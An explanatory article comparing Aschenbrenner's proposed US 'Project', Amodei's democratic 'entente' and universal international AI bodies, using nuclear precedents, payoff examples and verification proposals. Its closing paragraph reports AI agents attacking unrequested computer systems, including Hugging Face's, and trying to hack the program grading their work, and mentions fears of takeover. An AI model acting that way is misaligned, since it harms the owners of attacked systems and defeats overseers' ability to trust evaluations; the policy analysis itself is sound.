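# A US-led coalition or a universal body for advanced AI: Aschenbrenner, Amodei and their critics

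## What is the choice between a US-led coalition and a universal AI body?

Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about who should set the rules for the most advanced AI systems. Some want the United States and its democratic allies to build those systems first and then offer other countries terms. Others want an institution open to every state, including China and Russia, to be set up before anyone gains such a lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (June 2024) and Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) made the first position widely known. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to run its own programme, which he calls the Project. Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would share the benefits of AI with countries that join its side.

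### The two authors and what they stand to gain

Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The team was meant to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people would follow human intent. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and accounts of the reason differ. A course page at Aalborg University links the dismissal to security concerns he had raised, while the slides for Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024) mention allegations that he leaked sensitive documents. Two months later he published 165 pages on the coming decade of AI. Axios called the work a useful synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations, but said it relied on a lot of speculation, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

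In a biography for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), Aschenbrenner described his new investment firm as focused on AGI, and the Aalborg page puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion. *Situational Awareness* forecasts that many trillions of dollars will go into chips, data centres and power before 2030. A fund built around that forecast presumably does well if that spending happens, and an international agreement that slowed the build-out would probably hurt it.

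Amodei was a senior research scientist at Google Brain, then joined OpenAI, which he left to start Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. His host at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* introduced Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, meaning a company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic still has a clear commercial interest here. Limits on what Chinese developers can buy hold back its competitors, and a government that treats AI as a matter of national security is a customer. The Decoder, writing about Amodei's 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", noted the company's $200 million Pentagon contract and the complaint that it stokes fear to limit competition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the same essay as a warning that governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate the dangers.

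Self-interest does not fully explain these positions. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) lists executives linked to Anthropic among those who have urged a slowdown, which would cost Anthropic revenue. But neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei made a career in security strategy, so their claims about deterrence and arms control have to be judged on the arguments they give.

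### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at the level of skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across nearly all cognitive work. In his 2024 essay, Amodei uses neither term and instead describes "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and falls between the two. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

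A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to overpower any rival militarily. Aschenbrenner illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in. The US-led coalition, whose weapons he estimates were 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He reasons that if superintelligence compressed a century of military invention into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was.

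Nuclear weapons are the main difficulty with this argument. Iraq had none, and a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities has not lost in the way Iraq lost. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would find hidden submarines, sabotage missiles with swarms of tiny drones and build interceptors by the thousand. This is conjecture. If nuclear deterrence survived, second place in the race would be unpleasant but not fatal, and rivals would have less reason to abandon any agreement.

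Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to other countries. They matter because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are physical things that officials can count and trace. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes a common comparison, arguing that governments should treat AI chips more like uranium and keep tight records of where they go.

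### Who decides

A single national project leaves the decisions with one government. In the American case, the president and the security agencies decide, within whatever limits Congress and the courts impose. Allies have only the influence that Washington gives them.

In a coalition with entry conditions, the members make the decisions, including whom to admit and what newcomers must accept. A country that controls the chips and the best models can outweigh all its partners, even if no rule gives it more power. This kind of coalition also overlaps with a national project. Aschenbrenner, for example, puts his hope in an alliance of democracies led by the United States.

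A universal body admits any state that accepts its founding document, but how much say each state has depends on the voting rule. The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote, and its resolutions are mostly non-binding. The Security Council can issue orders that bind every member, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto them. Anyone who proposes a universal AI body has to specify which of these arrangements it would resemble. If it had the power to bind its members and kept the veto, the United States and China could each block its decisions, as they can in the Security Council now.

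### What such a body might do

People who argue about "an international AI agency" often have different jobs in mind for it. The least demanding is scientific advice, in which experts from many countries assess the evidence and publish their findings, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. This requires no one to hand over secrets or stop building, so fear that a rival will cheat is no reason to oppose it, though a government may find it slow or politicised.

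Setting standards goes a step further. States or laboratories agree on how to test a model for, say, its ability to help with a biological weapon, and on what result should count as alarming. National authorities can then apply the tests. But if no one enforces a standard, only those who choose to follow it will.

The strategic objections become serious once an agreement requires inspection. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply, and breakout is abandoning the agreement, or cheating on it, to reach superintelligence first. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that trusted and confidential ways to check claims about frontier AI could help prevent an arms race. Confidentiality is difficult because inspectors who learn enough to catch a cheat may also learn enough to help a competitor. *International Agreements on AI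 Safety* (2025), a review of recent proposals, separates auditing and verification from scientific consensus and standards, and adds incentives as another process. It recommends a treaty that sets extra requirements for development above a threshold of computing power.

States could also build advanced AI together. A laboratory open to all would share its methods with every member, which is nearly the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wants, since he thinks American companies already leak their key secrets to China. A smaller group of states could also develop AI jointly. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) proposes this for "bridge powers", countries outside the United States and China, which would pool their computing power and try to win back their researchers. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. That figure somewhat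 overstates the talent available to the plan, because it includes people who were born in a bridge power and now work in America.

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because countries would find it too easy and too tempting to break out of it. Even if he is right, his objection applies to limits on development and the inspections that would enforce them, not to an advisory panel or a shared testing standard.

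### The nuclear precedents

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, President Truman's representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work worldwide, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no country could veto the punishment. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

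The Soviet Union objected to losing the veto and to the order of the steps. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, with controls to follow. Baruch's order would have required the Soviets to open their country to inspectors while the Americans still held bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further in the Security Council. The Soviet Union, whose bomb programme was already under way, tested a weapon in August 1949.

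Sceptics of a universal AI body can point out that the most ambitious scheme of this kind failed even though the leading power had proposed it. Supporters can answer that the leading power wrote terms that preserved its monopoly until the end. Historians still dispute whether Stalin would have accepted any inspection, so it is hard to say how much those terms mattered. The proposed body would also have had powers of ownership and punishment, so the 1946 attempt did not show whether a weaker body could have worked.

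The arrangement that did last combines an agency and a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates from 1957 and grew out of "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed in 1968 and in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, and promise only to pursue disarmament in good faith. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let IAEA inspectors check that no nuclear material goes missing. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five weapon states accept inspections only where they volunteer for them.

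Nearly every country has joined on these terms. The IAEA is unequal too. Any UN member can apply to join, but a board of 35 governments makes most of the important decisions, and it reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. When the board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it can report the case to the Security Council, where the five weapon states hold vetoes. The regime slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but didn't stop it. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty and built bombs. North Korea signed, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006, a clear case of breakout.

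Amodei's 2024 essay compares the coalition's offer to other countries with Atoms for Peace. Aschenbrenner also cites this history. He says the United States offered help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime, and that American military power underwrote the bargain. He calls this the only path "that's been shown to work".

His account leaves out the Soviet Union, which had ended the American nuclear monopoly almost twenty years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty together because neither wanted more nuclear states. France and China did not join until 1992. The precedent therefore supports an unequal regime that widens over time. It gives much less support to the idea that one bloc must first win the race, because neither of the rivals that drafted the treaty had won.

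### Where the universal efforts stand in late 2026

The United Nations now has two standing efforts on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all member states. Neither can inspect a lab or order a company to stop.

Pressure for something stronger grew in the autumn. The Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. By that day, the signatories included the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, among them Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but the United States and China had not signed.

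At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must also extend to the companies that build the systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He was asking for standards and some checking of compliance, not a Baruch-style authority that would own the technology.

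The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, is broader than an alliance and much looser than a treaty. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI appear on both lists of companies. (The Canadian list has ten companies and the Dutch one nine, without Sakana AI.)

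The signers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training. Many of the other commitments are loosely worded. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signers will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The Canadian version calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification, an important difference.

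Who did not sign the declaration matters more than its wording. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. She also noted that the declaration contains no shared risk limits. Amodei joined the meeting and his company signed, so the best-known advocate of a democratic coalition has put Anthropic's name to a text open to non-democracies such as Bahrain, a monarchy. Anthropic gave up little by signing, and a company can want common testing rules while still wanting China denied chips.

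### A starting point or a goal

Aschenbrenner qualifies his objection to arms control, calling any such balance extremely unstable "at least in the early phase around superintelligence". He wants American leadership partly because he sees no other realistic way to get a nonproliferation regime. Amodei described a coalition that would keep admitting countries until even its adversaries were better off accepting its terms. Neither man would start with a body open to all states, though they don't rule one out eventually. Critics such as the physicist Max Tegmark reject the strategy itself. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls it fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security.

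Two claims therefore need separate tests. One is that a universal body cannot come first, because rivals would cheat and could not be caught in time. The other is that a coalition with a decisive advantage would later open its institutions to the states it had overtaken, on terms they could accept. Evidence that a state could easily break out of an agreement supports only the first claim. The second claim also concerns a different situation from that of 1968, when the United States was bargaining with a rival that could still destroy it. A coalition with a decisive advantage would face no such rival.

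## What is Aschenbrenner's "Project", and why does he expect a treaty to fail?

Aschenbrenner argues against an early treaty because he expects AI to improve so fast at some point that a country a few months behind could never catch up. He thinks no government would keep a promise to hold back under those conditions. His objection is much weaker if AI improves more gradually.

### From automated research to a decisive advantage

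The first step is an AI system that can do an AI researcher's job. Its owner can then run many copies. In the chapter *IV. The Project* of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines a hundred million copies making a decade's progress in a year, which he calls an intelligence explosion. He expects it to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and to produce superintelligence by 2030.

The owner would then use superintelligence to develop weapons and gain a military advantage like the US-led coalition's in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months' lead might suffice if the intelligence explosion is fast enough, because AI systems could go from roughly human-level to far superhuman in that time. He grants that the need to build factories and test new weapons could slow this down. But he thinks the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking alone.

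Aschenbrenner also has to show that somebody else could win. Situational Awareness argues that China could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms", although many people in 2024 thought export controls had put it out of the running. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip was only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip on performance per dollar. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he expected power to constrain the largest clusters more than chips would. He thought American labs were well ahead on algorithms, but that Chinese spies could easily steal these, along with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A country that stole the weights of an automated researcher could start its own intelligence explosion.

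Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly to allow time for safety work. With a two-year lead, the democracies could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion, or move much of their computing power to research on controlling the systems. If the lead were only two months, he expects both sides would race without restraint, and he thinks a narrow win would probably be pyrrhic.

The United States may not have had the lead this requires. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, a quarter of the lead Aschenbrenner calls healthy. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence.

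### How the Project would work

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim about the Project "not normative, but descriptive". He forecasts that the mood in Washington will turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and that officials will start asking whether America needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. He then expects the leading labs to merge, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He dates this to "27/28" in one place and "late 26/27/28" in another.

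He mixes these forecasts with advice, often using the phrase "we will need". He wants the government to get involved a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, so that it has time to secure the labs and build a working organisation. He also wants the Senate to confirm the Project's key officials. Someone could accept his forecast that Washington will take over AGI but reject his advice and work to prevent the takeover.

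Aschenbrenner expects the government's relationship with the labs to resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture that also includes the big cloud companies. The labs would not necessarily become government property. He writes that they will "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). Companies could return to civilian products once the dangerous period had passed, as Boeing did when it used bomber technology for the 707 airliner.

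The government would command the Project because, Aschenbrenner argues, a chief executive in sole control of superintelligence could overthrow the state. Congress would fund it and provide some oversight, which it could not do for most of the Manhattan Project because few of its members knew that project existed. Beyond that, he relies on existing American institutions, and he admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks on the Project would operate. Supporters of a national project also expect trouble setting it up. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, and building a secure national programme "wouldn't be easy".

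Aschenbrenner's model for working with close allies is the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled British and American work on the atomic bomb. Each side promised never to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Aschenbrenner would bring in Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and NATO countries for their industry. He expects these partners to act as a check on how America uses superintelligence.

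The history of the Quebec Agreement should make those allies cautious. Britain did give its consent before the US used the bomb on Japan. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut off nearly all sharing of nuclear weapons information, even with Britain. Most members of Congress had never heard of the agreement. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1952. An ally that wanted a lasting say over the Project would need a treaty ratified by the Senate, and even then a later president might withdraw.

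The wider offer would be open to non-democracies, and he models it on Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use superintelligence offensively against countries that accepted the offer. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on technology with military uses. China would get its offer, including a guarantee of noninterference, once it was clear the United States would win.

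### Why he expects a treaty to break down

Aschenbrenner argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see what it could gain by reaching superintelligence first. He draws a comparison with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so a secret crash programme by either would have changed little. If both had cut to zero, a side with a handful of hidden bombs could have dominated the other. He thinks an agreement to stop short of superintelligence resembles an agreement to cut to zero, because a small head start would give a large advantage.

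An example with invented figures shows how this argument depends on the chance of detection. Suppose keeping a treaty is worth 60 to a state, an undetected breakout is worth 100, and a detected breakout is worth 0 because the other states stop it. If *p* is the chance of detection, the expected value of breaking out is 100 × (1 − *p*). Keeping the treaty is worth at least as much when *p* is 40% or higher.

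The example leaves out how fast the others can react. If they detect a breakout too late to reverse it fully, it might still be worth 50. The expected value of breakout is then 100 − 50*p*, and the probability of detection has to reach 80% before compliance is the better choice. This version fits Aschenbrenner's argument better, since he expects a few months to matter so much.

Most importantly, the example omits each side's fear that the other will break out. Suppose that a state gets 0 if it complies while its rival secretly races, and 30 if both race. Suppose also that the chance of detection is 50%, well above the original threshold. A state that fully trusts its rival should comply, since it can expect 60 from complying and 50 from breaking out. But if it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is above 25%, breaking out becomes the better choice. Enough suspicion on either side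 will therefore make the treaty collapse, even if neither government wants dominance.

### What winning would be worth

All these figures depend on the assumption that winning the race is worth more than a treaty that both sides keep. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, dispute that assumption using Aschenbrenner's premises that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that governments know it. They argue that rivals would have reason to attack the leading project, that the leader might lose control of what it built, and that the few people in charge of the project could overpower their own democracy.

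If AI improved gradually, other states could keep pace and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. The argument for racing therefore depends on a sudden jump in capability, which would also leave the least time to work out how to control the resulting AI.

Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, and describe a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table fits their description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they say verification can be far from perfect.

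By the same reasoning, if an undetected breakout in the earlier illustration had a 40% chance of ending in a disaster worth 0, its expected value would fall from 100 to 60. A state that trusted its rival would then have nothing to gain by cheating, even without inspectors. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

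Aschenbrenner accepts that a close race would be extremely dangerous, and his answer is a bigger lead. He could also reply that leaders act on the risk they perceive, whatever the true risk is. In an example from Katzke and Futerman that supports this reply, a government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that if it abstains there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If that government regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control, it will build. Avoiding this outcome would require both governments to share a fairly pessimistic view of the technology, and Katzke and Futerman assume that view more than they show how to produce it.

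### Sabotage before the finish

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say they think rivals would also use a two-year lead as time to act against the leader. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They predict "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a standoff in which any state that bids for dominance can expect others to disable its project. Rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and eventually missiles. Burying a huge data centre would take years longer than building one above ground, and it wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

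Katzke and Futerman add a dilemma about secrecy. If Chinese spies can get into the Project, China keeps pace and the lead disappears. If they can't, China may decide that an attack is its only remaining option.

Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote to Situational Awareness that states will have a big incentive to disable enemy clusters before someone gains a permanent lead. He proposes offering China a deal partly to prevent a last-ditch attack, but the offer would come when American victory is already clear, after China's best moment to strike.

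According to the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he wants nuclear deterrence to cover strikes on American data centres. That might work against missiles, but it is much less credible against covert sabotage. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, and no president would threaten nuclear war over a failure that might be a software bug.

MAIM could also fail. A rival has to recognise in time that a project has become dangerous, and its sabotage has to set the project back by more than a few weeks without provoking a wider conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. Aschenbrenner has a similar fear, since he noticed in 2024 that forecasts for AGI and for China's readiness to invade Taiwan both clustered around 2027.

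Hendrycks and his co-authors are closer to Aschenbrenner on treaties than their criticism of a Manhattan Project suggests. They call a moratorium without verification toothless, and they expect states to break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it. But they don't think one side has to win first. They want the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections, and ultimately hope for a slow, jointly supervised route to superintelligence.

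### Inspections and warning time

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows what those inspections might involve. The United States and China would first form an Executive Council, then bring in as many other countries as possible, with sanctions for some of those that refused. The council would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations by computer chips), and runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. The ban is strict enough to have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the draft's figures.

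Governments would also have to find existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden clusters using data on power use, supply records and reports from whistleblowers.

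Counting chips isn't enough, because algorithms improve. The draft uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 operations could achieve what takes 10^24 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. The research restrictions look like the hardest part to enforce. Aschenbrenner thinks a one-hour call could convey a leading lab's key algorithmic secrets, and chip inspections would not detect such a call.

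Inspectors would also have to distinguish a forbidden project from ordinary commercial AI development. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would be separate from civilian AI. The size would help inspectors, but the separation is more doubtful. Private companies do most frontier development, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out, and they train their most capable general models to sell them.

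Aschenbrenner's best objection to the draft would be that it leaves the chips in place, so a country that walked out could use its existing clusters at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that a breakout might take a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and the factories. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and relies on verification and determined enforcement to stop a rogue state. That is plausible for a small country, but nobody could easily force the United States or China to stop. If either walked out, the agreement would again depend on the threat of sabotage.

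Scher and colleagues also concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and that the United States would give up its lead by signing. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which Aschenbrenner's breakout argument does not rule out.

### His political forecasts in December 2026

Some officials quickly took up the idea of a national project. In November 2024, five months after Situational Awareness appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. No such programme exists two years later. The leading labs have not merged and still compete, and their top researchers have not moved to a government site.

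The nearest thing to the Project so far is the "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. It is a task force to coordinate federal policy and talk to companies, consumers and religious groups, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. Trump had not said by the next day what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The announcement did not give it a laboratory or a computing cluster.

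The director of national intelligence leads the group, which fits Aschenbrenner's forecast that the security agencies would get involved around now. But Trump announced the group days after saying that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, a responsibility the Project would take away from them.

His advice to build the big clusters in the United States, which came with a warning against "dictatorships that offer easy money", has fared worse. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* described technology companies planning data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and in May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. These plans don't count against his forecasts, because he was recommending what America should do.

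Aschenbrenner's deadline for the Project, 2027 or 2028, has not passed. When it does, people may still disagree about whether he was right, because he predicted only "some form of government AGI project" and allowed for an arrangement that looks like defence contracting. Separate Pentagon contracts with rival companies shouldn't be enough to confirm his prediction. His predictions that the labs would merge and that a core research team would work at a secure location are easier to check.

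## What is Amodei's "entente", and how has it changed since 2024?

Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei wants democracies to reach powerful AI first, but he proposes a coalition of states, while Aschenbrenner forecasts a single American project. Governments would control access to chips and bargain with the rest of the world, while private companies kept building the models. Amodei has kept to this outline since 2024, but he has asked for a bigger lead and now wants to use part of it to slow down.

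### The 2024 strategy

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed an "entente" in which democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced chips, expand their own AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. He thought the resulting advantage might be only temporary. He took the name from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the US government.

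The coalition would use that advantage to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. The carrot was a share in the benefits of AI. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes him as saying the coalition would offer this to "a wider and wider group of countries" in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

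He also hoped that AI would help people in autocracies get around censorship, and so help to democratise those countries. This makes his offer less attractive to Beijing than Aschenbrenner's in one respect, because Aschenbrenner would promise China noninterference once an American victory was clear.

The entente does not require a merger of the leading labs or a secure government site, so it is easier to start than the Project and puts no single organisation in command of superintelligence. But several companies would still be competing with one another, so a coalition that wanted to slow down would have to restrain its own firms as well as its rivals. That problem became central to Amodei's plans only in September 2026.

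### A larger lead

In January 2025, Amodei (2025) and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged the new administration to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". Later that month, the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched American models at lower cost. Some people took this as proof that export controls had failed. Amodei replied, in an essay reposted as *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls*, that DeepSeek's progress made the controls "even more existentially important". By December, Anthropic was telling the Senate, in testimony by Chhabra (2025), that chips and the tools to make them were the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

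Anthropic put a figure on the lead in May 2026. Its *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for the year 2028. In one, Washington has tightened its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling further away. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad. To reach the first outcome, Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centres, punish unauthorised "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and promote exports of American AI. All of these measures would also help Anthropic's business.

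Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Yet it says American models lead by "at least several months". It attributes the small gap to smuggling, rented foreign chips and distillation. If that is right, closing the loopholes could lengthen the lead considerably. But talented researchers may also be able to do a lot with fewer chips, in which case even strict controls might not produce a lead of one or two years.

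The paper describes a continuing contest for advantage and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argues that a few months could decide the outcome. Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but says these talks will go best while the United States has a large advantage.

### The coalition of June 2026

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, described the coalition in more detail and gave it six operating goals. Its members would:

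- share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries;
- coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and work together to catch people who misuse AI;
- spread the benefits, for example by harmonising medical approvals so that new drugs reach patients sooner;
- defend one another with AI-led cyberdefence, drones and shared intelligence;
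- reject AI-powered repression;
- cooperate on economic policy, because a jobs crisis in one country can spread to others.

Like-minded democracies would join first. Other countries could follow if they met the coalition's standards, which include civil-liberties safeguards against AI-powered repression. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," Amodei writes. If it doesn't, he thinks the coalition would still put democracies in the best position to contain and outcompete repressive governments.

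Amodei promises that each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs". A state can freely accept conditions on how it treats its citizens, as countries do when they join the European Union. But he also wants to make staying outside "less and less attractive", and a country that needs advanced chips for its economy and defence might feel it had little choice. He doesn't say who would judge whether a member met the standards, or how members would vote. On a strict reading, the United States, the coalition's most important member, would not qualify, because several of the safeguards he recommends are not yet law there.

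In December 2025 the US government announced Pax Silica, a coalition that offers allies American software and AI infrastructure in return for access to their chip-making, critical minerals and advanced production. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Anton Leicht described this as a move from alliances based on shared values to alliances based on mutual technological leverage. Pax Silica resembles the supply-chain part of Amodei's plan but leaves out its democratic conditions. Current Affairs had already called Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic".

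### Marines and swordsmen

Amodei's case for urgency depends on how much advantage a lead gives. In the June essay, he writes that a country with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. To support this, he imagines 100 million AI "geniuses", with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and so on. The example illustrates how a country might use powerful AI, but it doesn't show how large a military gap would result.

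Amodei's own earlier forecast implies that a three-year lead would open a much smaller gap than the one between medieval swordsmen and the Marines of 1942. More than 400 years separate the two, so AI would have to produce over 130 years of military progress every year to open that gap in three years. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, or about ten years of progress per year. If weapons advanced at that rate, a three-year lead would amount to about 30 years of progress. That is close to the gap Aschenbrenner estimated for the Gulf War, and would still be an enormous advantage against an enemy without nuclear weapons.

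Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a better model becomes military dominance, since people still have to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the units that will use the drones. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China is most likely to lead in applications, because it already outdoes America in most advanced manufacturing. A lead in cyberattacks would need fewer factories, so Amodei's comparison is more plausible for cyberattacks than for drones.

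### Pacing the frontier

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

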